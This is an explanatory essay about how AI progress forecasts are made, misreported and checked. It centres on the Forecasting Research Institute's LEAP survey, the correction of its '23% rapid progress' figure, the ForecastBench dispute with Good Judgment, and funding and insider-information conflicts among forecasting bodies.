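Suppose every expert answered the literal question and expected one panelist in ten to misjudge progress, whether or not it was rapid. The published 23% would then imply only a 16% chance of rapid progress.

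Nobody knows how many experts answered the literal question. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. titotal suspects that many others did too, because the question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what FRI was asking. So neither 23% nor 16% reliably shows what the experts believed. The more careful-sounding description, "a 23% chance that the panel will choose 'rapid'", repeats the footnote's mistake.

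### How FRI corrected it

None of the paper's 23 authors caught the error before publication. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted it within days. FRI quickly accepted a smaller point, that its summary should have described "rapid" as the best match of the three scenarios. But one of the paper's authors defended reporting the answers as probabilities, and after arguing the point a few more times, Bouchard asked titotal to take over. By December 2, about three weeks after publication, FRI had corrected the paper and its forum announcement. Both now report that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

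FRI still defends asking about the panel because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. FRI couldn't then score forecasts of the scenarios themselves, but it can count the panel's votes. It plans to survey the panel in December 2030. If the membership has changed too much by then, it will recruit a new panel with the original mix of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% industry staff and 10% economists.

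Karger's second defence was that even if a panelist will call progress "rapid" whatever happens, their prediction of what their peers will say may still be useful, and FRI can reward them if it is accurate. titotal replied that a single question can't separate a panelist's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to say "rapid" may think AI has an even chance of progressing that fast, or may think the panelists answer at random.

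titotal would first ask how likely each scenario is, and then ask what share of the panel would recognise it if it happened. FRI couldn't score the first answer, but it already asks questions that it will never score. In the same survey it asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of inventions such as electricity. Murphy and colleagues call that question "inherently subjective" and offered ten prizes of $200 for thoughtful explanations instead of paying for accuracy. They could have treated a direct question about the scenarios in the same way.

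FRI's AGI question from spring 2026 also depends on the panel's opinion, but it at least asks for a probability instead of a share of votes.

Karger also thought critics were exaggerating the importance of the error, because the paper had five main findings and several pieces of evidence for each. titotal accepted that an error on one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the rest. But only a handful of the 18 covered AI progress in general, and FRI had cited this one twice in its announcement, so people were always likely to quote it.

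The finding it supported, that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do, probably still holds. But the paper's summary of the leaders' views was also imprecise. Murphy and colleagues wrote that laboratory leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, one of the leaders they quote, said in August 2025 that AGI might come in the next five to ten years, possibly at the lower end of that range, which means 2030 at the earliest.

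### A demanding "slow" scenario

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios rather than the arithmetic. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It resolves most customer complaints and produces songs as good as a major record label's, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of AI with such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%, and pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. A panelist who sees this description labeled "slow" may take it as the least progress possible and raise all their estimates.

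One of the paper's authors replied that FRI had asked for the best match, so people who expected less could still choose "slow". The author added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. FRI had tested a version that also described AI's current abilities, but dropped that part to keep the survey short.

Letting panelists choose the best match gives each of them an option, but the label can still influence their choice. This format also makes the answer hard to summarise, because "slow" covers everything from a complete standstill to robots that load dishwashers. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless described the 28% for this scenario as the chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels", although working household robots would be an advance beyond that.

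Bouchard's estimate now looks much less plausible for software. By May 2026, METR had measured a model that could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, so completing half of the eight-hour tasks no longer seems a remote possibility. Some of Bouchard's doubt may still be justified for household robots.

### The "most bullish" superforecasters

On February 23, 2026, FRI published LEAP's fifth survey and a blog post summarising it. In one question, FRI asked when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public. In its post, FRI called superforecasters the "most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

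Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to the word "bullish". It pointed to a passage in the full report that FRI had left out of the post. There, FRI said many forecasters thought AI did well on questions with plenty of data but struggled with geopolitics. Others thought the test favoured AI, because FRI compares new systems with forecasts that people made once, in 2024.

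AI developers also get another attempt every two weeks, and one respondent wrote that a system would eventually pass by chance. Suppose a system slightly worse than the superforecasters has a 5% chance of ranking above them by luck in each round. Over 26 independent rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. ForecastBench's rounds aren't fully independent, which would lower the figure, but a respondent could reasonably forecast an early win for AI without thinking it would mean much.

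FRI's sentence was accurate, since superforecasters gave the earliest date. FRI also wrote in the post that the significance of the achievement "is debated", a caveat that Good Judgment quotes but gives little weight. But FRI didn't tell readers that some of the people who gave early dates also doubted the test. Good Judgment was right to object, because that doubt changes what "bullish" means.

The word "bullish" also obscured how much later the forecast was than FRI's own. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues had extended the trend in AI's scores and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Even the "most bullish" group's median was at or beyond the late end of that interval. Some of the gap may be because beating superforecasters is harder than matching them. The superforecasters also had a reason to give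 a late date, since AI threatens their paid work, and this makes their relatively early date a little more credible.

The argument resumed in July, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters and wrote on X that several models were "statistically indistinguishable" from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* called this clickbait and said FRI had put its caveats too deep in the thread for most people to see.

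"Indistinguishable" means only that a statistical test didn't find a clear difference. A small enough test would find no clear difference between almost any two forecasters. FRI gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a result at least this unfavourable to the system 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures are 14% to 16%. FRI's blog post lists the main weaknesses under "Caveats", including that the comparison with 2024 gets less reliable over time.

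Good Judgment has also chosen its figures selectively. In February, it claimed that superforecasters were "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI system on market questions, based on error scores of 0.40 and 0.59. The AI system's error was 48% larger, but one could equally say that the superforecasters' error was 32% smaller. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus for the claim that professional forecasters had won every contest against AI "by a large margin", but their lead in the spring 2026 contest was small enough to be due to chance.

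Good Judgment adds that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It publishes no data on this, so outsiders can't check the claim. FRI plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects this to produce another snapshot that will soon be out of date, and would prefer a continuous public contest on questions chosen by real decision-makers. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* nevertheless calls the benchmark a serious research project.

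### What news reports keep

The news site Aigazine reported that experts put "23% odds" on rapid AI progress by 2030. That mistake came from FRI, which had first published the figure as a probability. Aigazine added its own error when it wrote that AI would "handle" 18% of American work hours by 2030. LEAP had asked about hours in which AI *assists* people, which include hours when people are still working, such as when they use a chatbot to check a letter.

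The 18% was also only the median. Murphy and colleagues combined each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement between experts, and the middle half of the resulting distribution ran from 7% to 35%. Aigazine left the range out, so its readers couldn't tell how uncertain the forecast was.

The starting figure was also misleading. The paper and Aigazine both present 18% as an increase from 4.1% in November 2024, a little over fourfold. But FRI had shown its panelists a starting figure of 2%, from an earlier version of the study that measured it, so they were forecasting a ninefold increase. If they had seen 4.1%, some would probably have given higher answers. The paper explains this in a footnote, which few journalists will read.

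Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, reports that the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The figure is correct, but a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less. Readers who see only the median will assume more agreement than there was.

Even someone who has read the LEAP paper could easily confuse its numbers. It contains another 23%, the share of experts surveyed in 2025 whose central forecast had AI scoring at least 90% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030. The 23% for rapid progress is a predicted share of votes in 2030. Neither figure is a probability, but a hurried writer could easily report either as one.

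FRI's correction didn't reach every copy of the error. The website ETC Journal hosts a version of Murphy and colleagues' paper with the old wording. An automatically generated summary under the corrected announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum still says that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. People searching for the result may find one of these first.

Officials also hear forecasts directly from AI companies, often with no probability attached. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. Barack Obama drew attention to a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A claim that something "could" happen is almost impossible to score. LEAP can give officials a more definite forecast, but only if their briefings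 include the range of experts' answers. A briefing could say, for example, that half of the experts expected AI to assist in between 9% and 30% of work hours in 2030. That one sentence would show officials how much the experts disagreed.

### Judging results and judging method

An intermediary loses almost nothing if its forecast for 2050 is wrong. LEAP is due to run until 2028, more than two decades before its median date for AGI. By 2050 its funders will have spent the money, and many of the people who ran it will have retired or moved to other work.

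Even if critics waited for the outcome, one result would be weak evidence of an intermediary's reliability. If AGI arrived in 2035, LEAP's experts could point out that they had given it about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Judging an intermediary on results takes many resolved forecasts, and only its short-range questions can provide them within a few years.

Critics can judge an intermediary's method without waiting to see how AI develops. They can check whether the published sentence matches the question, who answered and who refused, and whether the intermediary admits its mistakes. Bouchard and titotal did this within a month of publication. But a careful method doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because the whole panel can be wrong about AI even if the intermediary words its questions perfectly and reports every answer faithfully.

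It is also unclear who should answer for a bad forecast. LEAP quotes its panelists without naming them. If the rapid scenario comes true, readers won't be able to ask the panelist who called it "unhinged" what went wrong, but FRI will, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that such repeated surveys could help identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

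Anonymity also has advantages, since it lets an employee contradict the boss. It has long been part of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing each other's. Naming people doesn't make them accountable if their claims are vague. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Nobody can score that forecast, because he gave no probability and no test for whether it had come true.

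### Who pays for the forecasts

Open Philanthropy funds a large share of the AI forecasts that people cite. According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP's funders are Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls, a private donor. Open Philanthropy also funds ForecastBench, introduced in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), and has given money to Metaculus. So when Metaculus and LEAP agree, they are less independent than their different methods suggest.

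Open Philanthropy also spends heavily on reducing the risks from AI, so it might welcome forecasts with early dates and high probabilities of catastrophe. But LEAP's experts expect AGI much later than company leaders do, and the median superforecaster in the XPT put the risk of extinction from AI well below 1%. These results are decent evidence that Open Philanthropy doesn't dictate the numbers. It could still influence forecasts less visibly, by deciding which questions get money or which people hear about a survey.

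FRI also has an interest, unrelated to donors, in the attention its own benchmark brings. It runs ForecastBench, asks its own panel when AI will win on it, and announces the results. A milestone on the benchmark brings FRI attention whether or not the benchmark measures what decision-makers need.

The clearest conflict over funding involved OpenAI, which paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a test that LEAP and other surveys use in their questions. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, although it agreed not to train on them and Epoch kept some back for testing. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced an unusually high score for its o3 model, so people who forecast FrontierMath scores before then didn't know that one of the companies being tested had paid for the test. Epoch later said it should have been more open with the mathematicians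 who wrote the problems.

### Inside information

Staff at AI companies sometimes know the answer to a forecasting question before the public does, and they could use it to profit in a prediction market. In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 cost 15 cents. An employee who knew the announcement was coming could have bought 20,000 shares for $3,000, if enough were for sale at that price, and collected $20,000.

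Such trades would make the price more accurate, so some economists tolerate them. But the profit comes from other traders, who may leave if they suspect they are betting against employees, and AGI contracts already have few traders. Employees can also influence what their company announces and when, so a contract on an announcement gives them a reason to change the outcome.

When a price jumps from 15 to 30 cents, onlookers can't tell whether an employee has leaked the answer or a few people have believed a rumour.

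Money matters less on panels, because the prizes are small. Of LEAP's 76 industry experts, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Some may know unpublished test results when FRI asks about next year's benchmarks. They can improve the forecast by using those results, or give a vaguer answer to keep them confidential. The panel has 339 experts, so these 20 can't move the median very far.

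### Checks that readers can use

Several intermediaries already give readers ways to check their work:

| Body | What readers can check | Review of past forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The history of the crowd's forecast on each question | Staff scored its AI questions in 2023 |
| FRI | Question wording, results and extracts from explanations | Scored 38 questions from its 2022 tournament |
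| AI Futures Project | Dated updates with reasons for each change | Graded *AI 2027* twice |
| Epoch AI and AI Digest | Who answered and how each question resolved | Scored 421 people's forecasts for 2025 |
| Good Judgment | Scores on its public site, but not its comparisons for clients | Has published no review of long-range AI forecasts |

An intermediary can't change its past forecasts once they are archived. Anyone can see, for instance, that the Metaculus crowd gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% about two weeks before it happened. But the intermediary can still advertise its successes and leave others to find its failures.

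Reviews of past forecasts are more convincing when the results are unwelcome. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reported that superforecasters had no overall advantage over experts, although much of FRI's work relies on superforecasters. When most questions in LEAP's fourth survey were still open, FRI wrote that LEAP's median expert appeared to be "substantially underestimating" AI progress. Epoch AI described its respondents as roughly "junior AI professionals" who expected human-level AI by 2040, so readers know whose opinions they are getting.

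Forecasters who grade their own forecasts choose which ones to include, as the AI Futures Project did in its second grading of *AI 2027*. An outsider has less reason to leave out the failures. Dominus could recalculate ForecastBench's market scores only because FRI publishes the data, and he released his code so that others could check his work.

Publishing the exact questions matters just as much. Bouchard found the LEAP error because FRI had printed the full wording in an appendix, on page 104. If FRI had released only the summary and footnotes, readers could not have known that the 23% wasn't a probability.

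This kind of checking depends on volunteers, who have no duty to continue it. Two other questions in LEAP's first three surveys also ask for a percentage of the panel. titotal thought they looked less confusing at a glance, but didn't have time to examine them.
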